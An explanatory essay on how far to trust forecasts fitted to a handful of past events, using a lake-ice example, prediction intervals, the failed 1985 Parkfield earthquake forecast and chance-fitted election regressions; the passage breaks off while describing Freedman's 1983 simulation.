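# How far to trust a forecasting model fitted to a few past events

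## What does it mean to trust a model about one future event?

A forecasting model is a rule, equation or curve that turns known facts into a forecast. Some models are based on many past cases, such as a car insurer's records of millions of drivers, and their makers find out every day how well they do. Other models are based on only a few cases. In 1985, seismologists forecast the next earthquake at Parkfield, California, from six earlier ones. Jack Pitney, in The Christian Science Monitor's *The problem with predicting presidential elections*, counted only 17 to 20 elections that models of US presidential elections could use. Some forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given capability extend a trend only a few years old. In all these cases, somebody has to decide how far to believe a forecast about a single future event.

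### Nine springs out of ten

Suppose a woman runs a ferry on a mountain lake that freezes every winter. She cannot sail until the ice breaks up, and by early March she has to decide whether to hire a crew for the middle of April. Her notes cover ten springs, in which the ice broke up on 8, 9, 10, 13, 14, 18, 19, 22, 23 and 24 April (sorted by date, not year). From them she draws a rule that the ice breaks up late (after 15 April) if the snow at the jetty is more than 60 centimetres deep on 1 March, and early (by 15 April) otherwise. The ice was late in five of the six years with deep snow and early in all four years with thin snow. The rule therefore matches nine of the ten springs, and the exception is a year of deep snow in which the ice broke up on 10 April. It is now 1 March of the eleventh year and the snow is 80 centimetres deep, so the rule predicts a late break-up.

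A model's fit is how closely it reproduces the events used to build it, and this rule fits well. But the ferry owner chose it after seeing all ten dates. She could have drawn the line at 50 centimetres or at 70, measured the snow in February, or split the springs at 12 April, and she would have kept whichever version sorted her notes best. She can't choose the rule to suit the eleventh spring, because she doesn't yet know its date.

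An out-of-sample test removes that freedom by applying the rule, unchanged, to events that were not used to build it. Suppose a neighbour finds a diary with snow depths and ice dates for eight older springs. If the rule matches seven of the eight, the ferry owner has considerably more evidence that it works. If it matches only four, her nine out of ten probably owed much to where she set the cutoff. The second result is called overfitting. An overfitted model matches accidents of the past data as well as the regularities, so it predicts new events less accurately than the ones it was fitted to. Simple methods are less prone to this than complex ones, but even a rule with one cutoff can overfit if its author tried enough cutoffs.

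Without the diary, her only out-of-sample test this year is the eleventh spring itself, the event she wanted to predict.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The rule matched nine of the ten past events, but this does not mean the ice has a 90% chance of being late this year. The ten events include four springs with thin snow, which have little bearing on a spring with deep snow. The share of matches also means little without the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a broad class of similar cases. If the ice had been late in nine of the ten years, predicting "late" every March would also have matched nine. The base rate of late ice here is five in ten, so always predicting "late" would have matched five, and the rule has at least beaten that.

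The probability that the model gives for the next event is a different number. The ferry owner's rule, as she phrased it, gives only "late", not a probability. She can get one by counting. Five of the six springs with deep snow were late, so the probability is 5/6, or 83%. That figure depends on choices she made. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on such choices, even the 1/6 for a face of a die. Somebody first reduces the situation to a few features (snow depth, and not wind or autumn rain) and then applies a function that turns those features into a number. With other features, or a smooth curve instead of a threshold, the same ten springs could have given 70% or 97%. Any such figure is also calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

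What the ferry owner needs is the probability that a careful person should hold, given the model's answer and everything else she knows, including the chance that the model is wrong. A rough version of the sum goes like this. Suppose she thinks it an even bet that her rule has caught something real. If it has, she accepts 83%. If it has not, the snow tells her nothing and she falls back on the base rate of 50%. Her own probability is then

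0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.50 ≈ 0.67.

The even bet is a judgement that no formula can derive from ten dates. Someone would give this rule less weight after watching her try twenty rules, and more after seeing it match seven of the eight springs in the diary. At 90% she might not bother with a crew for mid-April at all, but at 67% it could be worth paying a small retainer to keep one available.

### What a probability for one spring can mean

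The eleventh spring will happen only once, and the ice will either be late or not, which raises the question of what "67%" measures. On one reading, a probability is a frequency in a class of cases, such as five late springs among six with deep snow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes two problems with this. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Every event also belongs to many classes with different frequencies, so a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers, or male non-smokers. Richard von Mises, who based his theory of probability on long-run frequencies, accepted that a single person's probability of death has no meaning. On the other reading, probability is a degree of belief, so 67% is how confident the ferry owner is, which shows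 in what she would pay for a retainer. This suits unrepeatable events much better, but two people with the same notes may hold different degrees of belief, and the reading does not by itself settle whose is better. In practice, people mostly combine the two readings by adopting the frequency in a class as their confidence about one member, a step that *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls "Group to Individual" inference. As Höltgen notes, the doctors who told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer presumably used a figure for women who carry a particular gene mutation. The past cases used to calculate such a frequency are called the reference class, and other doctors might have chosen a different one.

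On either reading, one outcome cannot show that a probability was right. The usual standard is calibration, which Höltgen defines for a finite set of events as the forecast probabilities adding up to the number of events that occur. If 100 events each have a forecast of 0.6, about 60 of them should happen. This definition is useless for a single event because the sum is then just the forecast. Only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can equal the outcome, so a forecast of 67% fails whatever happens to the ice.

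However, the framework in *On Individual Risk* allows the set to contain events of different types, with different information about each, so the ferry owner could keep one tally for her forecasts of ice, fuel prices and ticket sales. Höltgen also proves that if a person's forecasts are calibrated within each group of events that have the same stakes for her, she can work out in advance the total that her decisions will bring, though not which of them will turn out badly. Trusting a probability about one event can therefore mean believing that acting on many like it would serve her well.

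### A range for the next outcome

A crew wants a date, so a forecast of "late" is too coarse. The ten ice dates have a mean of 16 April and a standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from their mean) of 6 days. We can use these figures to compute two quite different ranges. An interval for the average estimates the mean date over very many such springs. A prediction interval is meant to contain the next single outcome with a stated probability, if the model is right.

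WPI's *Predicting a Future Observation*, a handout from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, derives the second in a few lines. Let the n past values have mean m and standard deviation s, and use m as the forecast. The forecast then misses for two reasons. The mean of a few values is a little off the true mean, which contributes a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the true standard deviation. The next value also has its own scatter around the true mean, which contributes σ². The two errors are independent, so the variances add up to σ²(1 + 1/n). Nobody knows σ, so s stands in for it, and the prediction interval is

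m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n).

The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, t is the distribution's 97.5% point, which leaves 2.5% of the distribution above t and 2.5% below −t. This factor allows for s being only an estimate, since a few values can easily lie closer together than values from the same process usually do. The interval for the average has the same form, with √(1/n) in place of √(1 + 1/n).

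For the lake, n is 10 and t is 2.26. The interval for the average runs from about 12 to 20 April. The prediction interval is 16 ± 14.2 days, from 2 to 30 April, which is wider than the whole spread of dates in her notes. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the prediction interval is always √(n + 1) times as wide, here 3.3 times. Mistaking one interval for the other is therefore a bigger error with more data, because the interval for the average keeps shrinking while the next outcome stays just as scattered. Stephen Luko and Dean Neubauer, in a 2011 column for ASTM Standardization News, the magazine of a standards body, compare the two intervals on 22 measurements of how strongly a coating sticks to an alloy. Their 95% interval for the mean is 12.14 to 15.28. Their formula gives roughly 6.2 to 21.3 for the 23rd measurement, and a range meant to hold all of the next five runs from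 3.43 to 23.99.

The factor t grows quickly as the number of events falls. The values of t below come from a table by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2015). The last column uses the lake's standard deviation of 6 days in every row.

| Past values (n) | t for a 95% interval | t · √(1 + 1/n) | Half-width if s = 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 4.97 | 29.8 days |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.05 | 18.3 days |
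| 10 | 2.26 | 2.37 | 14.2 days |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 12.8 days |
| no limit | 1.96 | 1.96 | 11.8 days |

The WPI handout includes a real example that belongs near the top of this table. A researcher measured the blood sugar of four diabetic rats that had an artificial pancreas and got values between 149 and 266. The 95% prediction interval for a fifth rat runs from 5.6 to 392.4.

The snow rule narrows the range for the lake less than its nine matches suggest. The six springs with deep snow have a later mean, 19 April, and a smaller standard deviation, 5.1 days. But a range based on six springs uses a larger t than one based on ten, so the half-width is again 14.2 days. If the ferry owner assumes that dates scatter equally in deep-snow and thin-snow years, she can estimate the scatter from all ten springs and reduce the half-width to about 11 days. Even then the range starts on 8 April, a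 week before the date that counts as late under the rule.

The 95% is itself the frequency with which the method succeeds. If people repeatedly took a sample, computed an interval and then drew one more value, 95% of the intervals would contain their new value. The calculation also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For averages, this assumption matters little once a sample is fairly large. For a single outcome, a larger sample doesn't solve the problem, as the handout warns, because the next value still comes from the process's own distribution, whatever its shape. NIST's *PREDICTION LIMITS*, a manual page for statistical software, also lists small samples and forecasts of one new value among the cases where departures from the bell curve do the most harm. Ten ice dates are too few to show whether the lake occasionally thaws very early.

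### The assumption that the next event is like the others

All of this assumes that the eleventh spring comes from the same process as the first ten. Luko and Neubauer state that the future sample must come under the same conditions and from the same population or process as the original one. More complicated models also depend on this condition. *Forecasting*, a long review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), describes the belief that patterns in past values will help to predict future ones as a premise of forecasting theory. It adds that every model that produces probabilities rests on assumptions about the process behind the data.

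A short record can hardly test this premise. Suppose the ferry owner worries that the climate around the lake is warming and compares her first five springs with her last five. With a standard deviation of 6 days, the two averages would have to differ by almost 9 days to be statistically significant in a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test would usually miss a shift of 5 days, yet a shift of that size would have moved the ice dates of 18 and 19 April to the early side of her line and cut the base rate of late ice from five in ten to three in ten. With a hundred springs, fifty in each half, the same test would detect a difference of about two and a half days.

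Even a record of a hundred springs could not rule out a change that began after the last of them. A long record can show whether the rule kept working through earlier changes, such as a run of warm decades or a new dam, but a record of ten springs seldom includes any. To find out whether something has changed since her last record, the ferry owner has to look outside her notes, at how snow affects ice and at what is happening around the lake. If a power station upstream began releasing warm water this winter, she should set the rule aside, and she could not have known to do so from its nine matches or its 95% interval.

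## What happened to the forecast built on six Parkfield earthquakes?

Parkfield is a small town in central California, almost on top of the San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of roughly magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985), both of the US Geological Survey (USGS), fitted a straight line to five of these six dates and forecast the next earthquake for 1988.0 ± 5.2 years. People usually quoted this as a 95% chance of an earthquake before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993), this was the first earthquake prediction approved by the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, an expert panel. The USGS and the state of California then each contributed a million dollars to install instruments around the fault.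 The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, almost 17 years after the forecast's central date.

Bakun and Lindh fitted their line without the 1934 earthquake, which came about ten years earlier than the line predicts. Most of the later argument about the forecast concerns that omission.

### A fault that seemed to keep a timetable

The Parkfield forecast, unlike the ferry owner's snow rule, was based on a theory of why the events should repeat. Northwest of the town, the two sides of the fault creep past each other steadily and produce only small earthquakes. To the southeast, the fault is stuck and seems to move only in great earthquakes. A patch about 25 kilometres long between these two stretches sticks for a couple of decades and then slips by about 60 centimetres. The creep next to this patch hardly varies, so Bakun and Lindh argued that it strains the patch at a constant rate and makes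 it break at regular intervals.

The earthquakes also resembled each other. Seismographs in Europe and the Americas recorded very similar traces in 1922, 1934 and 1966, and the sizes calculated from them agreed within the measurement error of 10 to 20%. In both 1934 and 1966, a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before the main earthquake. Seismologists call such repeats characteristic earthquakes, and USGS traces the idea of a characteristic Parkfield earthquake to a 1979 paper by Bakun and T. V. McEvilly. The evidence for the older events was much thinner. No seismogram shows where the 1881 and 1901 earthquakes began. The 1857 event was a foreshock of the great Fort Tejon earthquake, and Bakun and Lindh could say only that the foreshock was probably near Parkfield.

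The table gives the earthquake dates, the gaps between them, and the line Bakun and Lindh fitted. The misses are recalculated from the dates, and a minus sign means the earthquake came before the date the line gives.

| Earthquake | Years since the previous one | Date on the line | Miss in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1857 | | 1857.9 | −0.9 |
| February 1881 | 24.1 | 1879.6 | +1.5 |
| March 1901 | 20.1 | 1901.3 | −0.1 |
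| March 1922 | 21.0 | 1922.9 | −0.8 |
| June 1934 (left out) | 12.2 | 1944.6 | −10.2 |
| June 1966 | 32.1 | 1966.3 | +0.2 |
| September 2004 (not yet known) | 38.3 | 1988.0 | +16.7 |

The first three gaps between the earthquakes were nearly equal, but the next two were 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh explained both odd gaps with a single assumption, that the 1934 earthquake came early. By their figures, creep adds 2.8 centimetres of overdue slip a year and each earthquake releases 60, so the patch normally needs 60/2.8, or about 21 years, to reload. By June 1934 it had been loading for only 12 years and had built up 34 centimetres. If it still released the full 60, it ended up 26 centimetres below its usual starting point. It then had to build up 86 centimetres to reach its breaking point again, which would take almost 31 years, until early 1965. The next earthquake came in June 1966. On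 this account, the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 were two intervals of regular length, and the earthquake between them came early.

The model assumed that an earthquake could come early but not late. A nearby disturbance could set off the patch early, but once the strain reached the breaking point over the whole patch, the patch had to fail. An early earthquake would still have come before the forecast's 1993 deadline, so only a late one, which the model ruled out, could prove the forecast wrong.

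Bakun and Lindh also suggested that a magnitude 5.0 shock may have set off the 1934 earthquake. It struck about 3 kilometres to the northwest 55 hours earlier, and its rupture ran towards the place where the main earthquake began. This is plausible, but similar shocks in 1956 and 1975 were not followed by a main earthquake. The 1975 shock came only nine years after the last earthquake, when the patch had less strain to release. The 1956 case is harder to explain, because by the model's figures the patch then had about 37 centimetres of overdue slip, slightly more than in 1934. Bakun and Lindh admitted in a note that they did not know why a trigger had worked only in 1934, and that such events might be "statistical fluctuations".

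There was some evidence for treating the 1934 earthquake as special. Assuming it came early explained two odd gaps between earthquakes, and the 1966 earthquake fell within a few months of the fitted line. But the record contained no other early earthquake against which to test this explanation.

### Where the 5.2 years came from

The line is

date = 21.7 × event number + 1836.2,

where 1857 is event 1, 1966 is event 6 and the next earthquake is event 7. With one more decimal in the slope, event 7 falls at 1988.0. Three quantities then determine the width of the range.

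The squared differences between the five dates and the line add up to about 3.7. Estimating the line's slope and starting level from five points leaves 3 degrees of freedom, so the dates scatter around the line with a residual standard deviation of √(3.7/3), or 1.1 years.

The forecast also lies beyond the data, so an error in the slope has room to grow. A prediction interval for a line therefore needs one more term than the interval for the ice dates. The five event numbers used in the fit (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) have a mean of 3.2, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 14.8. The factor for event 7 is

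√(1 + 1/5 + (7 − 3.2)²/14.8) ≈ 1.48.

Finally, t for a 95% interval with 3 degrees of freedom is 3.18. Multiplying the three gives

1.1 × 1.48 × 3.18 ≈ 5.2 years.

This reproduces the published figure, so the arithmetic was sound, and the large t value allowed generously for having only five points. But the scatter used in the calculation, 1.1 years, is that small only because the 1934 earthquake was left out. Including it in the fit raises the residual standard deviation to 4.4 years and changes the forecast to 1983 ± 17 years. *Comparison with the forecast*, published by the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN) after the 2004 earthquake, also attributes the narrow window directly to the hypothesis about 1934.

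In a note at the end of the paper, Bakun and Lindh called the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited", because it had only 3 degrees of freedom and the bell curve seemed not to apply. The note also gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993, from a separate analysis of long-term probabilities, compared with 31% if earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate. Neither the main text nor the summary included any of this, and people remembered the 95%.

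### Putting 1934 back

A straight line through the dates assumes that the fault follows a fixed calendar, so that an early earthquake does not delay or advance the ones after it. A simpler approach drops the calendar and treats the gaps as five draws from one distribution, with the clock starting again after each earthquake. The five gaps have a mean of 21.9 years and a standard deviation of 7.2. With the formula used for the lake and t = 2.78 for five values, the next gap should be

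21.9 ± 2.78 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 21.9 ± 22 years.

Counted from June 1966, that gives 1988 ± 22 years, or roughly 1966 to 2010. The centre is the same as Bakun and Lindh's, but the range is four times as wide. It includes September 2004, when the earthquake happened, although the method gave only about a 5% chance of a wait that long. The line with 1934 restored misses the earthquake, because its range ends around the start of 2000. Keeping the exception in was therefore not enough to cover the outcome, which also depended on whether the forecaster assumed that the earthquakes followed a fixed schedule.

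A range of 1966 to 2010 is of very little use to an official who needs to know when to expect an earthquake, but six dates could not support a much narrower one. In their 1994 review, *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, USGS scientists Roeloffs and Langbein say the basic problem is that five gaps between earthquakes are too few to define a statistical distribution.

Other seismologists tried to make up for the shortage of Parkfield earthquakes with data from other faults. In 1987, Nishenko and Buland pooled repeat earthquakes from many parts of the world, dividing each gap between earthquakes by the average for its own fault. In the resulting distribution, about two thirds of gaps lie between 81% and 123% of the average. Roeloffs and Langbein report that this distribution gave an expected date of 1987 for Parkfield and a lower probability of an earthquake before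 1993 than Bakun and Lindh's forecast did. But Parkfield fitted the worldwide pattern badly. When James Savage, also of the USGS, generated artificial series of gaps from the distribution, only 2% of them matched it as poorly as the real Parkfield gaps did.

The earthquake had still not happened by October 1993, and the estimated chance that it would come before 1995 depended heavily on the choice of distribution. The chance was 30% using the worldwide pattern and 15% using the spread of Parkfield's own gaps. The list of dates was also open to dispute. A search of historical sources found two somewhat smaller earthquakes, in 1877 and 1908, that appear to have been on the San Andreas fault in the area. Adding them cuts the mean gap to 12.9 years, makes the gaps very uneven, and lowers the chance to 9%.

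Another study that Roeloffs and Langbein describe found that if a forecaster counts the current, unfinished gap as data, each further year without an earthquake lowers the estimated chance of one in the next year. This happens because the long wait suggests that gaps are longer and more variable than previously estimated. But strain on the fault keeps growing during the wait, which should raise the chance. With a hundred earlier gaps, one long wait would barely change the estimate.

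### What the chance of an earthquake before 1993 really was

Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, objected that the 95% probability depended on an "ad hoc" explanation of the 1934 earthquake. He argued that a less contrived forecast would have given about 60 ± 20% for 1985 to the end of 1992. That range runs from 40% to 80%, so six dates could not settle whether an earthquake in that period was less likely than not or quite likely. The five gaps between the earthquakes, with 1934 included, give about 55% for the same period, given that no earthquake had come by the start of 1985.

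Two years later, after the deadline had passed, *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (Savage, 1993) added a technical objection. A range of 1988.0 ± 5.2 years leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, and the early end lies before 1983. By 1985 everybody knew that the earthquake had not happened yet, so only the late limit mattered. A one-sided 95% limit puts the whole 5% at the late end. This lowers the value of t from 3.18 to 2.35 and moves the limit from 5.2 to 3.8 years after 1988.0, which is October 1991. By its own assumptions, the forecast had therefore failed more than a year before the deadline people were using.

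Savage's main criticism in 1993 was that Bakun and Lindh had not considered "less-contrived" explanations of the same dates, such as those that keep 1934. He added that these would remain the better explanations even if the earthquake came soon. A comparison of two models supports him. The regular cycle gave a 95% chance of an earthquake in the eight-year window, while earthquakes striking at random, once every 21.9 years on average, would give a 31% chance. An earthquake in the window would therefore have been only about three times as likely under the regular cycle (0.95 against 0.31). None came, and that outcome was about fourteen times as likely under randomness (0.69 against 0.05).

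Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, a paper for a 1995 colloquium, made a similar point with a slightly longer window. At one earthquake per 22 years, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − exp(−10/22), or 37%. An earthquake inside the window would therefore not have been enough to reject the null hypothesis the model had to beat, which was that earthquakes occur by chance at a steady rate. Jackson also observed that after the forecast failed, most of the scientists involved changed the model's parameters but kept the theory behind it.

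*Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment* (Kagan, 1997) gave the lowest estimate, a chance of less than 1% a year for an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the area. Kagan did not accept that six earthquakes at Parkfield revealed the local rate, because scientists had singled the place out for its earthquakes. He instead based his estimate on how fast the fault deforms and on the general rule that small earthquakes far outnumber large ones.

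| Assumption | Chance of an earthquake from 1985 to the end of 1992 |
|---|---|
| Regular cycle with 1934 left out, as people usually quoted it | 95% |
| Estimate in Bakun and Lindh's note (to spring 1993) | 67% |
| Savage's less contrived forecast | 60 ± 20% |
| Five gaps with 1934 kept in, bell curve | about 55% |
| Random earthquakes, one per 21.9 years | 31% |
| Kagan's null hypothesis, under 1% a year | under 8% |

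Every row except the last uses the same earthquake dates. The official review, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, concluded that the forecast should have included the probability that the model's assumptions were correct, as well as the scatter of the data around the line. The ferry owner's sum gives a rough estimate of how that would have changed the forecast. Someone who gave the regular cycle a 50% chance of being real, and otherwise assumed earthquakes were random, would have arrived at 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 63%, close to the figure in Bakun and Lindh's own note.

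### Was the regularity there at all?

Kagan's paper also raised a more basic doubt about how Parkfield was chosen. Seismologists knew of many faults and paid attention to Parkfield because its earthquakes looked regular, rather than picking it at random and then discovering the regularity.

The regularity of the Parkfield record is much less surprising if someone picked the record out because it was regular. One measure of evenness is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, which is 7.2/21.9, or 0.33, for the gaps up to 1966. If earthquakes struck at random at a steady rate, five successive gaps would be at least that even only about 1.6% of the time. But people who looked through 44 stretches of fault, each with six random earthquakes, would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one so regular. Kagan concluded that the pattern was likely to turn up by chance if somebody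 had selected it from the available earthquake catalogues, and that the null hypothesis could not be decisively rejected. The similar sizes of the earthquakes might also come from selection, because a list restricted to earthquakes of about magnitude 6 will contain earthquakes of similar size.

This argument shows only that chance could have produced the pattern. Its weight depends on how many comparable records people had searched, and records of six similar earthquakes on one short stretch of fault were rare. Roeloffs and Langbein cite a 1988 working group that found recurrence data as reliable as Parkfield's for only one other stretch of the San Andreas, its central creeping section. Steady creep on the adjacent section of the fault also gave Parkfield a physical reason to have regular earthquakes, which a randomly chosen stretch would lack.

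Kagan's own estimate did not do especially well either. He expected that the next earthquake might take several more decades, but it came seven and a half years after his paper appeared. The chance of an earthquake within that time was about 7% at most under his rate, and 29% at a rate of one per 21.9 years. One earthquake cannot settle the matter, but it counts somewhat against the lowest estimate in the table, though less than the empty window counted against the highest.

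Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, reported that simple models of recurrence had failed but allowed that the timing of the magnitude 6 earthquakes may not be random. That is possible, since the six gaps, including the 38-year wait, are more even than about 98.6% of random sets of six gaps. However, five of the six were already known when people chose Parkfield, and the only new one was the longest on record, which gives little support to the idea of a regular cycle. A wait of at least 38 years had a chance of about one in a thousand under Bakun and Lindh's line and about one in six under random earthquakes at the old average rate.

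Later forecasters have tried to allow for irregular events from the start. *Semi-Periodic Sequences and Extraneous Events in Earthquake Forecasting* (Nava Pichardo, Quinteros Cartaya and colleagues, 2014) applied to Parkfield a method that searches for a roughly regular series while allowing some earthquakes to belong to no series. The method also estimates the probability that the series is not due to chance. Others can examine how the calculation treats an event like the 1934 earthquake, though the method still has only a handful of dates to work with.

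### The earthquake of 2004

Like the earthquake Bakun and Lindh had described, the 2004 earthquake had a magnitude of 6.0 and broke the same section of the fault as its predecessors. But it started at the southeastern end and ruptured toward the northwest, while the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966 had all ruptured from northwest to southeast. CISN adds that no foreshock preceded it, although the matching foreshocks of 1934 and 1966 had been among the most striking signs that Parkfield earthquakes repeated a pattern.

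Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argued that the 2004 earthquake should not count as a late success, because it differed in character from the one forecast and a simple null hypothesis would have led people to expect such an event anyway. The second reason is reasonable at a rate of one earthquake per 21.9 years, which gives a 59% chance of at least one between the start of 1985 and September 2004. It is harder to defend at Kagan's earlier rate of under 1% a year, which gives at most an 18% chance. They also complained that later versions of the characteristic earthquake model have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to prove wrong.

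Whether the 2004 earthquake was late depends on the model. CISN divides the standard deviation of the gaps between earthquakes by their mean, using the methods of official California forecasts, and gets 0.44 for the seven earthquakes now on record. The ratio is between 0.3 and 0.7 for most faults with characteristic earthquakes, so by current models the earthquake was not late. This suggests that Parkfield is a fairly ordinary fault whose first few gaps happened to be similar in length. The 1985 forecast still failed, because it assumed far less variation.

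The outcome also counted against the physical argument that no Parkfield earthquake could be late. By the late 1980s, surveys of ground deformation had given the forecast independent support. Calculations from them put the next earthquake most likely between 1984 and 1989, and possibly as late as 1995. The calculations were probably right that enough strain had built up, but as Roeloffs and Langbein pointed out ten years before the earthquake, enough strain is necessary for an earthquake but not sufficient. The patch of fault held for years after it had recovered the slip of 1966. One rival theory required it to release all the accumulated strain when it broke, but it released only part, in another magnitude 6. The surveys and the earthquake record had agreed on the date partly because both forecasts relied on the assumption that the fault would break at a fixed level of strain.

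### What the forecast was good for

To its credit, the forecast gave a place, a rough size and a deadline in print, which few earthquake predictions had done. But Jackson noted that nobody had rigorously defined what would count as the predicted earthquake, and Jackson and Kagan thought the prediction too vague to meet the accepted definition of one. If a magnitude 5.6 earthquake had struck 20 kilometres away in 1991, scientists could have argued for years about whether it counted. As it happened, no significant earthquake struck anywhere near Parkfield in the window, so the forecast had clearly failed despite its vagueness. Seismologists could learn from that failure because the forecast had a deadline, which a prediction of an earthquake "sometime soon" would have lacked.

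The instruments were worth installing regardless of when the earthquake came. Harris and Arrowsmith call the 2004 earthquake the best recorded in the world up to then. One station measured shaking of more than twice the acceleration of gravity, among the strongest ever recorded. The measurements also showed that the fault released about as much energy by slow slip after the earthquake as in the earthquake itself. Perhaps the most useful result was that networks of strain meters, magnetometers, wells and seismographs recorded nothing statistically unusual beforehand. This shows that an earthquake of this size can happen without any warning that such equipment can detect.

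The experiment also produced false alarms. In October 1992, two months before the deadline, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck under the hill where the 1966 earthquake had begun. Officials publicly warned of a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours, but none followed. The official review still described the alert as a realistic fire drill, and California based a statewide plan on the Parkfield plan.

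While scientists were monitoring Parkfield, two earthquakes of magnitude 7 struck California near large population centres, where there was far less equipment. Critics questioned the wisdom of concentrating so much in one place. To defend the choice, the USGS needed only to believe that Parkfield was more likely than other places to have a moderate earthquake within the life of the equipment. It did not need a 95% chance of one before 1993. The official review found that the short deadline had led people to expect a quick result and then to think that the whole experiment had failed.

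That review, published in 1994, put the chance of an earthquake at about 10% a year. Its panel no longer agreed on any physical model of the fault, but it still considered Parkfield the likeliest place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake, probably within "a decade or so". It recommended that the USGS keep the instruments running, and they were still in place when the earthquake happened in September 2004.

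## How easily can a model fit a few events by chance?

Bakun and Lindh had a physical reason to expect regular earthquakes at Parkfield, but a model can fit a handful of events just as closely without any such reason. Shortly after the 2016 US presidential election, Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, told his students that he had a model that reproduced the popular vote in all ten elections from 1980 to 2016. It gave Hillary Clinton 51.11% of the two-party vote, exactly her actual share. As he explains in Mind Matters' *Election Models*, its only inputs were the high temperatures on election day in nine cities, such as Bozeman, Montana, and Broken Bow, Nebraska. He chose the cities because they were in small states and he liked their names. Some students began inventing theories about how the weather affects elections. Smith then showed them a second model, which used nine sets of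 computer-generated random numbers and also fitted all ten elections perfectly.

### Every predictor explains something

A regression multiplies each predictor (here a temperature) by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The weights and constant are set to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Nine weights and a constant make ten adjustable numbers, which can nearly always match ten outcomes exactly. For the 1940 election, which Smith had not used in the fit, his temperature model predicted minus 11% of the vote for Franklin Roosevelt, who received 55%.

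With fewer predictors the fit is no longer perfect, but it still flatters the model. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the outcomes that the regression explains. It is 1 if the regression hits every outcome and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook by Peng Ding, derives how R² behaves when the predictors have nothing to do with the outcomes. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, k meaningless predictors and n events give an average R² of

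k/(n − 1).

The formula holds because the regression's constant accounts for the average outcome, which leaves n − 1 independent ways for the n outcomes to vary. Each weight lets the regression remove the variation in one of these ways. For a meaningless predictor, which one is random, so on average it removes 1/(n − 1) of the variation.

| Events (n) | 1 meaningless predictor | 3 meaningless predictors | 5 meaningless predictors |
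|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 20 | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These are averages, and chance often produces a closer fit. With five meaningless predictors and ten events, about one regression in seven explains more than 80% of the variation.

Statisticians often report an adjusted R² instead, which is 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1). This removes the average benefit of adding meaningless predictors. For five predictors, ten events and an R² of 5/9, the adjusted value is exactly zero. But k counts only the predictors in the final regression, so if the modeller tried fifty others and discarded them, the adjustment doesn't correct for that.

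### A thousand rules and ten events

Even very simple models will fit by chance if somebody tries enough of them. Suppose that ten events could each have gone either way with equal probability, and that a yes-or-no rule has no connection with them. The rule matches each event with probability 1/2 and all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If somebody tries M such rules on n events, the expected number of perfect records is

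M/2ⁿ.

A thousand rules therefore produce, on average, about one perfect record over ten events. If the rules are unrelated, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 62%. Expecting one perfect record takes only 32 rules over five events, but about a million over twenty. A chance success is even more likely if the rule is allowed an exception.

A meaningless rule is also more likely to fit by chance when one outcome is more common and the rule predicts that outcome more often. If governments win seven elections in ten and an unrelated rule predicts a win seven times in ten, the rule matches each election with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. It matches all ten elections about 0.4% of the time, roughly four times as often as it would if wins and losses were equally likely.

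Smith also ran a search of this kind. He took the daily high and low temperatures in 25 cities, 50 variables in all, and used software to try all 2,118,760 combinations of five. Predictions from a model based on temperatures in Burlington, Cody, Dover, Elkins and Pocatello had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual votes from 1980 to 2016. Smith says the model then did an awful job of predicting the ten elections from 1940 to 1976.

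About one in nineteen sets of five meaningless predictors would fit ten events with a correlation of 0.94 or higher (an R² of at least 88%), so 0.94 is unimpressive after two million attempts. This model combined two practices that Smith distinguishes: overfitting, which is adding complexity to improve the fit, and data mining, which is searching many variables for high correlations.

### Freedman's simulation

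A more respectable procedure than publishing the best of two million regressions is to start with a long list of predictors, drop those that look unimportant, and fit the model again with the rest. The statistician David Freedman tested this procedure in his 1983 paper *A note on screening regression equations*. He generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, so no column had any real relationship to any other. He treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors.

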